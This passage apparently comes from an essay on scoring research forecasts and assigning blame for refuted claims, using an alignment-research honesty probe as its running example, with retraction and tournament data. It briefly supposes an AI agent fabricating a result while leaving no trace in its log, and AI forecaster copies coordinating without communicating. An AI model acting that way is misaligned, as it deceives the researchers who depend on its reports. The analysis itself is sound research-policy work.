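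Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who predicted others' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. Because these predictions were separate from participants' own forecasts, participants could say what they believed without giving up the bonus.

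The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. People who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the most accurate fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.4% and the least accurate fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

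*The Returns to Science* suggests that the better predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments best. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view can predict others well without understanding them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated others' forecasts of it, which fits this explanation. A fairer test of understanding would score people only on how well they predict the camp they disagree with.

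By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

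The short-run results also didn't help settle the disagreement about extinction. People's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued, so later results may be more informative. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### When a whole field is wrong

Every score based on agreement penalizes people for correcting a reassuring mistake that their field shares. Suppose almost everyone has read the probe's paper and gives the probe a 90% chance of still working in 2030. The reviewer who found the bug puts the chance at 40%, which is the right figure given all the evidence. The reference panel hasn't noticed the bug, so its median is 90%.

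| Reviewer's forecast | Penalty against the panel | Expected penalty against the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 65% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The answer that scores best against the panel is the least accurate of the three. The organiser would see no sign of the mistake, because two teams that share it agree almost perfectly. Adding more people who have read the same paper would only make the 90% look better supported.

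The tournament's AI questions show how this could happen. If the organisers had scored forecasts against the superforecasters' average of 9.7%, someone who said 24.6% would have received a penalty of 0.02, and someone who copied the superforecasters would have received none. If they had scored forecasts against what happened, the first person's penalty would have been 0.57 and the second's 0.82. The 2021 experiment also used superforecasters as the reference panel, but there they were more accurate than the participants.

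Agreement scores can also distort reports when nobody has made a mistake. Astral Codex Ten observes that forecasters asked about Covid policies could match the best study of those policies by finding it and reporting its results. Two teams that did this would also match each other. Suppose reviewers are estimating the share of false answers the probe will catch in 2030. The published results suggest 90%, one reviewer's own test suggests 60%, and the two are equally reliable, so that reviewer's best estimate is 75%.

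The other reviewers have read the same paper and run tests of their own, which the reviewer expects to average 75%, not 60%. The paper is therefore a better guide to what they will say than to the truth. They reason the same way, so everyone moves further towards the paper. If a share ρ of reviewers' motivation is to agree with others and the rest is to be right, they give their own test a weight of

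(1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ).

| Share of motivation that is agreement (ρ) | Weight on own test | This reviewer's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 9% | 87% |
| 100% | 0 | 90% |

Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper reaches a more favourable result because its model assumes that forecasters have only private evidence and no shared starting point. Real reviewers have read the same literature, so if they care only about their scores, their own tests don't affect their reports, and the panel repeats the claims of the paper under review.

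### Panels of AI forecasters

AI agents could supply the large panels that these methods need, but agents trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Suppose each of 100 agents typically misses the right probability by 20 points. If their errors are independent, their average typically misses by 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 14 points, the same as for two independent agents. Adding more agents with the same correlation could not reduce the error below that of two independent agents.

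The organiser could easily miss this. The agents' answers would differ from one another by about 14 points, and the usual formula for independent estimates would give a standard error of 1.4 points, a tenth of the real error. To estimate the correlation, the organiser has to compare the agents' errors on questions with known answers. That estimate may not hold for alignment claims, because the agents could all have absorbed the same published opinions about them.

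Reciprocal scoring makes the problem worse. If both teams consist of copies of one model, each copy can predict the other team just by giving its usual answer. Keeping the teams anonymous doesn't prevent this, because the copies can coordinate without communicating.

Mixing people with AI may bring in more varied evidence, but results are uneven. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), mixed prediction markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while people alone did best in economics and psychology. The samples were very small, with only five outcomes in one case.

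### Bringing in outsiders

One response to shared error is to choose the reference panel from outside the field. Outsiders may not share its assumptions, and they have less to gain from a reassuring answer. But if the panel also includes insiders, the outsiders have to outnumber them. If seven insiders on a panel of 12 say 90% and five outsiders say 40%, the median is still 90%.

Outsiders can also be worse informed, as the superforecasters were about AI progress. Outsiders who rely on the field's own papers will repeat its mistakes. An outside panel is most useful when its members can run tests themselves.

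Another approach is to ask people to predict each camp's forecasts separately, as the tournament did. This avoids choosing one panel as the standard and shows who understands both sides, but not which side is right.

### Adding some real outcomes

Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will test the probe, in which case the organiser scores the reviewer against the result, and otherwise against the panel. Someone who believes 40% and expects the panel to say 90% does best to report

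0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 90% = 87.5%.

Even if the organiser multiplies the score for a tested claim by 20, the best report is 64%. Replacing the panel score with a flat fee lowers it to 40%, so flat fees work better here, as they did with spot checks on students' marking.

If nobody will ever test a claim, outcomes on other questions can help only indirectly, by showing which forecasters to trust. According to Lehmann, a 2023 study by Atanasov and colleagues found that combining agreement scores on open questions with accuracy scores on resolved ones identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone. The advantage was greatest when few questions had resolved. But agreement scores predicted accuracy very well in one of the study's two datasets and barely at all in the other.

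In another method, choice-matching, each person answers one question that can't be tested and one that can. Reviewers might say whether a deleted model was hiding a goal, then forecast next year's results on tests for hidden goals. Each gets a score for their own forecast plus the average forecast score of everyone who gave the same answer about the deleted model. A small minority can then score higher than the majority if its forecasts are better.

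This works only if reviewers believe that people who share their view of the deleted model will make the forecasts closest to their own. The tournament gives little reason to expect such a link between long-run views and short-run accuracy. In a Polish study that tried choice-matching on support for solar panels, only 54% of participants believed in the link the method required.

### Paying for justified dissent

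A self-resolving market rewards dissent if the dissenter persuades later forecasters. The reviewer who moves the probe from 90% to 40% has a positive expected payment only if the chance of persuading them is above 42%. If the chance is 20%, the reviewer expects the market to close at 80% on average and does best to report 80%, which leaves most of the warning out of the forecast.

A reproducible bug may well persuade later reviewers, but a general suspicion that the field is complacent probably won't, even if it is correct. The tournament paid for persuasive arguments and still changed few minds, although that doesn't show which side should have changed its view.

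The organiser could reward evidence separately from forecasts by paying a fixed prize for any fault that an independent team can reproduce, whether or not the panel changes its median. Reviewers would then have no need to hide a fault to protect their agreement score, as long as the prize exceeds what they lose by disagreeing. In the example above, a reviewer who honestly forecasts 40% loses 0.25, so the prize has to be worth more than that. It also has to cover the time spent looking for faults, including searches that find none, unless the organiser pays for that time by the hour.

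## Dividing the penalty among coauthors

Suppose a reviewer wins that prize by showing that correct answers leaked into the probe's training data. The probe then fails its test in 2030, and the scorer has to divide the penalty for the refuted claim among three authors. Maya assembled the questions, Tom trained the probe and Ruth led the project. They published a joint figure of 90%, but their individual figures were 90% for Ruth, 70% for Maya and 50% for Tom, which average 70%.

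If the penalty for a refuted claim is 30 units, the scorer has several ways to divide it:

| Rule | Maya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full penalty for each | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| By contribution (50%, 30%, 20%) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| By what each could have known | Least | Most | In between |
| Separate confidence statements | 18 | 9 | 30 |

The last row scores each author's own probability and multiplies the Brier penalty by 37, so that a failed 90% costs 30.

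### Why shared penalties discourage checking

Any coauthor could have tested the probe on fresh questions before publication. Suppose this check takes 2 units of work and lowers the chance of refutation from 30% to 20%. It saves the team 0.1 × 30 = 3 in expected penalties, so it is worth doing. But with equal shares, the author who checks does all the work and saves only 1, so nobody checks. Dividing by contribution doesn't help, because even Maya would save only 1.5. The check is worth doing for an author only if they bear more than two-thirds of the penalty.

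Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no division of a team's loss among its members can give everyone the right incentive. An author has the right incentive only if their own penalty rises by 1 whenever the team's loss rises by 1. With three authors, the penalties then rise by 3 in total, so they can't add up to the team's loss. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who runs a scheme in which the payments don't have to add up to the loss, and a scorer could play that role.

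Coauthors who can see each other's work may not need an outsider. Each could contribute 0.67 towards the check and save 1. The problem is worst for work that nobody else can observe, such as reading a dataset carefully.

### Charging everyone in full

If each author faces the full penalty of 30, doing the check saves an author 3 and costs 2. But the authors may still wait for one another. If they don't coordinate and all check with the same probability, that probability settles at 18%. Each author then has a two-thirds chance that neither of the others will check, and 54% of the time nobody checks. The team can avoid this by assigning the check to one person.

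Full penalties can also stop people from working together. Suppose the paper brings 15 units of credit, which the authors split equally. With the check done, the project is worth 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 to the team. But each author gets 5 in credit and expects a penalty of 6, so none wants to publish. If employers give every coauthor the full 15, each expects to gain. The objection to full penalties is therefore weaker in fields where coauthors don't divide the credit.

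The two rules also affect who appears on the paper. Under equal shares, adding two honorary authors cuts everyone's penalty from 10 to 6. Under full penalties, someone who did essential work might ask to be left off.

The scorer could offset the deterrent by paying each author a flat 4 at registration. Each would then expect a net payment of 2, the same as with equal shares, and the check would still save 3. However, flat payments reward padding the author list of a safe claim. If the risk of refutation is 2%, each extra author collects 4 and expects to pay 0.6 in penalties.

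Authors who dislike risk may also refuse a scheme in which they could lose 26 after the flat payment. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work for risk-averse people. Among schemes whose payments do add up, a "massacre" contract works most widely. It punishes everyone but one member when the result is bad. This would be odd for coauthors, because the spared author could profit from the refutation.

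Another option is to make teams compete. In *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production*, the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the gap. In a laboratory game, this brought contributions close to the ideal level. For the probe, each author's penalty could be their own team's penalty minus that of a rival team of three. The check would still save each author 3, and penalties would average zero for equally reliable teams. But each rival would gain 30 if the probe failed, so a rival who spotted the bug before publication would have a reason not to mention it until afterwards.

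### Separate confidence statements

A single probability reported jointly doesn't show one coauthor's doubts, and a shared score can't reward that coauthor for having them. If each author privately gives the scorer a probability and gets a separate Brier score, each gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, whatever the others report.

Separate statements also reduce the overclaiming that comes from delay. Suppose every author gains 0.1 for each unit of published confidence and gives the later Brier penalty a weight of 0.25, as in the earlier example. An author who believes 70% would then prefer the following reports:

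| Arrangement | Best report |
|---|---|
| Joint figure, each author bears a third of the penalty | 100% |
| Joint figure, each author bears the full penalty | 90% |
| Separate statements, only the average published | 77% |
| Separate statements, sealed until 2030 | 70% |

Publishing the average weakens the temptation because changing one author's statement moves the average by only a third as much. Sealing the statements removes the temptation, but readers won't learn until 2030 that Tom was unsure.

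These scores reward authors for knowing whether the claim is true, not for making it true. If Tom found the leak, said nothing and stated 1%, he would score as well as if he had fixed the leak and stated 99%. To address this, the scorer can add a fixed penalty for refutation. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated probability, so authors still do best by reporting honestly.

### Causing an error and having reason to expect it

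How to divide the fixed penalty depends partly on how the mistake happened. Suppose catching the leak required two steps. Tom had to test the probe on fresh questions, and Ruth had to compare the results with those in the paper. Both skipped their step.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide the loss. It starts from a case where all three authors work carefully, then replaces each person's careful work, one at a time, with what they actually did. Each author's share is the loss that appears at their turn, averaged over all possible orders. The loss of 30 appears once there is a leak and at least one skipped step. It appears at Maya's turn in the four of six orders where she doesn't go first, so her share is 20. It appears at Tom's turn only in the order Maya, Tom, Ruth, and at Ruth's only in the order Maya, Ruth, Tom, so their shares are 5 each.

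Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* distinguishes causing an outcome from having had reason to expect it. It defines a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. In an election won 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote mattered. If the result is 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1. Maya's degree is also 1, since clean questions alone would have prevented the failure. Tom and Ruth each have a degree of 1/2, because Tom's test would have made a difference only if Ruth had done her part too, and vice versa.

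A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given their beliefs before acting. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10 each.

Suppose Maya used a standard script and put the chance of a leak at 2%. Tom had noticed suspiciously high accuracy and put it at 40%. Ruth had read only a summary and put it at 10%. Each of them thought any colleague with a step to do had a 50% chance of skipping it. Given a leak, Tom's responsibility would be 1/2 if Ruth skipped her step and 1 if she didn't, so he could expect an average of 0.75. His blame is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

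| | Shapley share of 30 | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Penalty in proportion to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 20 | 1 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Tom | 5 | 1/2 | 0.30 | 23 |
| Ruth | 5 | 1/2 | 0.075 | 6 |

Maya contributed most to the failure but had the least reason to expect it. Dividing the penalty according to blame assigns most of it to Tom, who was best placed to prevent the failure. His share is more than two-thirds, so running the check would have been worthwhile for him.

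To compute the Shapley value, the scorer has to know what would have happened under every combination of careful and careless work, which means eight combinations for three authors and more than a million for 20. For the degree of responsibility, the scorer needs the actual facts and a model of how the failure came about. The degree of blame also depends on what each author believed, which is much harder to establish years later.

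A coauthor's blame depends on whose beliefs the scorer uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for a patient's death is zero under the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. If a scorer used only actual beliefs, Tom could lower his penalty by not looking at his accuracy figures, so a better standard is what a careful person in Tom's job would have known.

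The scorer also has to keep blame separate from the confidence statements. If Tom's private 50% could be used as evidence that he suspected a problem, he would be safer writing 90%. Dividing a Brier penalty according to blame also gives authors a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose an author believes the probe has a 70% chance of working, bears a third of the penalty if it works, and expects to bear only a tenth if it fails. That author minimizes their expected penalty by stating 89%.

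### Who pays when a journal retracts a paper

Scientists don't usually pay fines for refuted claims, but a retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, can damage their careers. In *Costly Collaborations*, Mongeon and Larivière (2014) followed biomedical researchers from five years before a retraction to five years after it. Of 79 authors held responsible for fraud in investigations or notices, 45 published nothing in the five years after the retraction. They also compared 1,044 coauthors whom nobody had held responsible with 1,862 researchers who had other papers in the same journal issues.

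| | Fraud by a coauthor | Error | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published nothing in the next five years | 27.6% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| Change in median output | −50% | −39% | −18% |

The preprint gives 12.1% as the share of the comparison group that stopped publishing, but its own counts, 358 out of 1,862, make it 19.2%. With the corrected figure, coauthors of fraudulent papers were still more likely than the comparison group to stop publishing, but coauthors of erroneous papers were hardly more likely to. Coauthors' output fell more than the comparison group's after both fraud and error, and after fraud it fell most for first authors, who are often junior.

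The citation penalty after a retraction also depends on an author's standing. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 276 retractions of team papers where the authors hadn't reported the problem themselves and had no other retractions. They compared citations to the 732 authors' earlier papers with citations to papers that had followed the same citation pattern before the retraction. An author of average standing lost 10.8% of yearly citations, while the most eminent tenth lost little or nothing. Ordinary authors lost more if they had an eminent coauthor and much less if their coauthors were newcomers.

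Jin and colleagues explain this as readers guessing who made the mistake. Suppose careful researchers contribute a fatal error to 2% of their papers and careless ones to 20%, and readers are 95% sure that a professor is careful and 50% sure that a student is. If the two write a paper together and it turns out to be false, Bayes' rule lowers readers' confidence that the professor is careful to 89% and that the student is careful to 18%. If the student had written the paper with another student instead, readers' confidence in the first student would have fallen only to 31%.

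These guesses make a poor penalty rule, though they may be reasonable, because the professor, who probably had the most authority to order a check, loses least from skipping it. When several retracted papers shared one author, which made the culprit obvious, Jin and colleagues found no reliable effect of standing. A record of who did what could likewise help protect junior authors of alignment papers.

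As Jin and colleagues describe it, a 2017 study by Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found that eminent scientists suffered especially harsh penalties after fraud or misconduct, and that honest mistakes brought no significant penalty. The study mostly compared lead scientists across different retractions, including cases where the culprit was clear, so it is weak evidence about how coauthors of one paper share the penalty. An eminent scientist can lose more than a less eminent one who commits the same fraud, and still lose less than a junior coauthor when nobody knows whose mistake it was.

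Citation counts miss authors who stop publishing. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) linked 4,578 retracted papers to the records of 14,579 authors. Among those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. This figure leaves out everyone still publishing, and some of the exits may have had other causes. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 2,743 retracted authors with similar colleagues, which found that the retracted authors left earlier, especially when the retraction attracted attention. Those at the start of their careers were the most likely to leave.

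Authors who continued publishing retained and gained more collaborators over the next five years than similar colleagues did, although the ones they retained were less senior and less productive. Memon and colleagues found no clear difference in the quality of these networks for authors who had made honest mistakes.

### Authors who report their own mistakes

Authors who report their own error may avoid much of the damage from a retraction. Lu, Jin and colleagues found in *The Retraction Penalty* that citations to an author's earlier papers fell by 6.9% per year after a retraction, but not if the authors had reported the error themselves. Self-reported errors are probably more often honest mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that reporting alone prevents the loss.

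A scorer should reward authors for reporting their own errors rather than rely on readers to forgive them. Suppose the authors discover the leak in 2028 and see a 40% chance that anyone else will. If they stay silent, they expect a Brier penalty of 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33, compared with 0.81 if they report it. The reward must therefore exceed 0.48 to make reporting the better choice. It should be a fixed amount, since a percentage discount on the penalty would again encourage overclaiming. It shouldn't be too large either, because it reduces the net penalty for failure and so weakens the incentive to check before publication.

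The reward should go to the person who comes forward. Otherwise Tom bears the anger of his coauthors and gets only a third of the benefit. Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, suggest that whistleblowers also risk losing citations. After 36 US misconduct cases, 856 previous collaborators of the culprits, who had no part in the affected papers, received 8–9% fewer citations than 1,149 similar researchers. An earlier study, *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), found no such effect on people linked to retracted authors by coauthorship, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

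A scorer who uses retraction records to assign fault would also penalize some of the wrong people. According to EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), 3.3% of the most-cited scientists have at least one retraction, but the records don't always show misconduct, and some attribute papers to the wrong author.

### When an AI agent did the work

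Suppose an AI agent, rather than Tom, trained the probe. If the scorer still divides the 30-unit penalty by three, the agent's 10-unit share has no effect, because the agent has no money or career to lose. Maya and Ruth then have even less reason to check than if they had split all 30 units between them.

The simplest rule is to assign the agent's share of the penalty to whoever chose to use it and submitted its work. This fits current publishing practice. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, describes guidelines that emphasise human validation of AI-generated content and disclosure of how people used the tools. If Ruth ran the agent, she would take a penalty of 20 and Maya 10. Doing the check would then save Ruth exactly 2, which only just covers its cost, so giving her the penalty in full would be safer.

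But users can't find every fault. Suppose a flaw in the agent raises the risk of refutation by one percentage point on each of 1,000 claims by different users. At a penalty of 30 points, each user loses 0.3 points on average, so none of them would look for the flaw if the search took effort worth 2 points. The developer could save them 300 points in total by fixing it once, but has little reason to unless it bears part of the penalty. Penalizing the developer shouldn't reduce the users' penalties, though, or users would have less reason to check for the mistakes they can catch.

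Each party's share of the penalty should depend on what they could have known. If the agent's log shows a failed test that Ruth never opened, most of the blame is hers. If the agent invented the result and left no sign of it in the log, Ruth had little chance of catching it, and the developer should bear more of the penalty. The scorer can tell these cases apart only if someone has kept the log until 2030.

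The agent can also give its own probability before anyone sees the results. A Brier score wouldn't punish the agent, but users could learn from it how far to trust the agent's next claim, because agents make enough claims to reveal a habit of exaggeration. The claims still have to resolve, and by 2030 the developer will probably have replaced the model. These scores are therefore most useful for claims that somebody can test within months, while the same model is still in use.

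## Penalties for work that built on a refuted claim

The two later papers in the running example are about the same training method, which penalizes a model for every answer the probe flags. Let X be the claim that this method will make new models more honest. Priya claims "if the probe works on new models, then X", while Leo claims X without that condition. Each gives their claim a 90% probability, and in 2030 the probe fails its test.

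Priya's claim is void, like any conditional claim whose condition fails, so she gets no score. Leo's claim stays open, because the method might still have made models more honest even though the probe stopped working. The scorer has to test X directly.

Suppose X has a 90% chance of being true if the probe works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Since the probe has a 70% chance of working, the right probability for X is

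0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Leo assumed the probe worked and said 90%, which adds (0.9 − 0.69)² = 0.044 to his expected Brier penalty. He can fairly blame the researchers who published the probe for some of this, because they reported 90% confidence in it when they believed 70%. But even with their figure, he should have said 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. Their exaggeration therefore accounts for 14 of his 21 excess percentage points, and the other 7 come from ignoring the 10% doubt they had admitted.

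Small doubts like these add up. If each of five claims has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

### Splitting the loss along the chain

Log scores make it possible to divide a loss between the original authors and later ones. The chance that the probe works and X is true equals the chance that the probe works times the chance of X given that it does. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log score for the whole chain is the score for the probe plus the score for the step from the probe to X, which isn't true of Brier penalties.

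To use this, the scorer asks later authors for three probabilities: that the probe works, that X is true if it does, and that X is true if it doesn't. The scoring then has three parts:

1. The probe's authors get the ordinary log score for the 90% they published.
2. Later authors get the log score for their step to X, using whichever of their two conditional probabilities applies.
3. Later authors also answer for how far they relied on the probe. They get the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened to it, minus the logarithm of the probability its authors published for the same result.

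With 90% and 20% as the conditional probabilities, the scores are as follows. Higher is better.

| What happens | Probe's authors | Later author who gives the probe 90% | Later author who gives it 99% | Later author who gives it 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe works, X true | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.36 |
| Probe works, X false | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.21 | −2.55 |
| Probe fails, X true | −2.30 | −1.61 | −3.91 | −0.51 |
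| Probe fails, X false | −2.30 | −0.22 | −2.53 | +0.88 |

A later author who adopts the published 90% loses nothing extra when the probe fails, while one who reports 99% loses another 2.30 points. Later authors can't change the published figure, so subtracting its logarithm from their scores doesn't affect which report gives them the highest expected score. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects to gain 0.15 points over the published figure. Once that correction is public, the scorer should measure later papers against 70% instead of 90%, so that nobody earns points by copying the correction.

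Leo's paper would score badly under this rule. With these conditional probabilities, he can assign 90% to X only if he is certain that the probe works, so its failure would give him an infinite penalty unless the scorer treated certainty as, say, 99%.

The rule also closes a loophole in Priya's wording, which would let an author avoid being scored by making every claim conditional on something unlikely. Because the rule asks for the probability of X if the probe fails, her paper gets a score either way.

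### One error, five failures

Suppose five papers each make a claim that depends on the probe exactly as X does, and nothing else connects the claims. Each claim has a 69% chance of being true. Because they share the probe, there is about a 10% chance that all five are false, compared with about 0.3% if they were independent.

One wrong assumption shared by all five claims is a likelier explanation for the failures than exaggeration by the five authors or an unreliable field. A scorer who treated the failures as independent would probably blame the authors or the field. With these numbers, the outcomes of any two claims have a correlation of 0.48, so the average score of all five is about as noisy as the average of 1.7 independent claims.

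When several claims fail because they built on the same refuted claim, counting each failure separately misleads readers of the scores. It doesn't weaken authors' incentive to report honestly, because each author's expected score depends only on their own report and the chance that their own claim is true.

The same problem comes up with real retractions. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) identified 589 biomedical papers whose findings nobody should rely on. These came from only 334 cases, because some cases involved several papers with data faked by the same person, for example, or several that used the same contaminated materials. The study therefore grouped papers by case when calculating margins of error. A scorer can do the same by recording the cause of each failure. If one author writes all five papers, the scorer should also count that author's reliance on the probe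 only once.

### Citing a claim without relying on it

Before penalizing dependent work, the scorer has to know which papers depend on the refuted claim. A citation alone doesn't show this, since people also cite work to criticize it or to give background. Fu and Schneider propose a stricter test in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*. They call a statement a "keystone" if the argument for a paper's main finding might not hold without it.

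Fu and Schneider tried the test on a programming error in a widely used method for working out the structure of molecules. One script in the method gave different results on different operating systems because they sorted files in different orders. The paper that reported the error named ten others as affected. Fu and Schneider found that six of them were safe. Three had cited the method to justify a standard statistical fit, two had used only steps that came before the faulty script, and one had mentioned the method as a past success. The other four had used the affected calculations, but their results were wrong only if they had run the script on the wrong system, which none of them reported.

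The largest study of dependent results comes from medicine, where researchers combine several trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted trials, 312 of which had gone into 4,095 meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses and recalculated them without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%, while about four-fifths of the meta-analyses kept both the same.

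The surviving results may still be false, because the remaining trials may have faults of their own. Most of these analyses also had plenty of other evidence, since retracted trials typically made up only a sixth of the total. Analyses with fewer trials changed more often, and in 5% of the meta-analyses every trial had been retracted. A paper that rests only on the probe is much more exposed than a typical meta-analysis.

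A simple measure of dependence is the gap between the probabilities the later authors give their claim if the earlier result holds and if it doesn't. X has a 90% chance if the probe works and 20% if it doesn't, so the gap is 70 points. A paper that cites the probe only as background has a gap of zero. Authors would have to state these numbers at publication, before anyone has a reason to deny relying on the probe. For older papers, somebody has to read the argument, although Fu, Schneider and Blake tested ways to automate the search for citations an argument depends on in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers* (2021).

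### Should a widely used claim cost its authors more?

The case for a larger penalty is that a false claim does more harm when more people build on it. The coauthors' check, for example, takes 2 units of work and lowers the probe's risk of failing by 10 percentage points. If each later project loses 10 units when the probe fails, the check saves each project 1 unit on average. It isn't worth doing for one project, but for five it saves 5 units. Authors who bear none of those losses have no reason to take the extra care. They also often know that others will build on their work, because they advertise their method as a foundation.

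But penalizing authors for everyone's losses could stop them from publishing useful work. Suppose each later project also gains 10 units if the probe works. With a 70% chance of success, each project has an expected gain of 4 units, so five projects have an expected gain of 20. If the probe's authors have to cover the losses and receive none of the gains, their expected loss is 15 units, and they would do better to keep the probe to themselves. Crediting them with 5 units for each project that succeeds would make publication worthwhile again.

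Later authors can test the probe before using it, state their doubts or avoid relying on it. If the original authors bear every loss, later authors have less reason to take these precautions. A rival could also increase the original authors' penalty by registering careless projects that depend on the probe.

Multiplying the penalty by the number of dependent papers can also distort the original forecast. People who build on a false claim may notice problems and give up, which would leave false claims with fewer dependent papers than true ones. If false claims had half as many by the time of the test, failures would count half as much as successes, and authors who believe their claim is 70% likely to hold would get the best expected score by reporting 82%.

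A better rule would set the size of the penalty at publication, according to the use the authors invite. A probe described as "ready for use in training" would carry a larger penalty if refuted, and a larger reward if it succeeded, than one described as preliminary. This would give authors a reason to be careful without penalizing them for strangers' decisions. The scorer can also test claims that others are likely to build on before many people have done so.

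### How the penalty spreads after a retraction

Science already has informal penalties, but they depend only loosely on whether a paper relied on the discredited work. Azoulay and colleagues studied papers on the same topics as 1,104 retracted ones, excluding any that shared an author. They compared citations to these papers with citations to other papers in the same journal issues. After a retraction, the related papers received 5.7% fewer citations per year than the comparison group, and the gap widened over time. New publications and government funding in the affected fields also fell.

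Papers that had cited the retracted work lost the most. Related papers that had cited one of the 589 unreliable papers lost 14.8%. Papers that the retracted work had cited gained 6.1%, perhaps because researchers went back to earlier, sounder results.

Azoulay and colleagues found that citations to related papers fell by 7.8% on average after retractions for deliberate deception, but did not fall on average after retractions for honest mistakes. If the losses occurred only because related papers relied on false results, honest mistakes should have caused them too. Academics cited related papers less, while scientists at companies hardly did, even though both groups reduced their citations to the retracted papers themselves to the same extent. This suggests that academics partly feared for their reputations, although fraud may also make people suspect that other results in the field are false.

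Avoiding a whole field can discard true claims along with false ones. In 2005, Woo-Suk Hwang's team published a paper claiming to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and the journal retracted it within a year. Researchers then neglected the paper's lesser claims too, until a Harvard team showed in late 2007 that some of them were useful. A scorer can avoid that mistake by testing X separately instead of assuming that X is false because the probe failed.

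Retractions also reduce citations to the same authors' earlier papers, which could not have depended on the refuted claim. Lu and colleagues found a 6.9% loss for these papers, and the average author had 26 of them. When the authors hadn't reported the error themselves, their earlier papers together lost about 2.4 citations a year, close to the 2.9 that the average retracted paper lost. The losses reached papers up to four citation steps back from the retracted one. Readers may reasonably trust such authors less, but a score for dependent work should not include that judgement about people.

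### Why refuted claims stay in use

Many people keep using retracted work. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Citations can continue for more than ten years, and in nursing research, 47.2% of all citations to retracted papers came at least a year after the retraction, according to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*.

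Errors can also spread through papers that never cite the original. In a case study described by Hsiao and Schneider, 35 papers repeated the methods or results of one retracted paper. Another 161 papers cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on the retracted information without citing its source.

Even careful reviewers miss retractions. Of the 847 systematic reviews in Xu and colleagues' study, 38% were published after at least one of the trials they included had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

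Refuted alignment claims may last even longer, because the refutation usually comes in a later paper or post and nobody retracts the original. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half, but noted that a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. A public register of claims could help by alerting people whenever the probability changed for a claim they had listed as a foundation.

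Responsibility should then move to the people who keep relying on the claim. Suppose a refutation in 2028 lowers the public estimate for the probe from 90% to 5%. The scorer measures papers published after the refutation against the 5%. An author who still assumes 90% loses 2.25 if the probe fails, while one who assumed 90% in 2027 loses nothing for relying on it.

### Passing credit through a dependency graph

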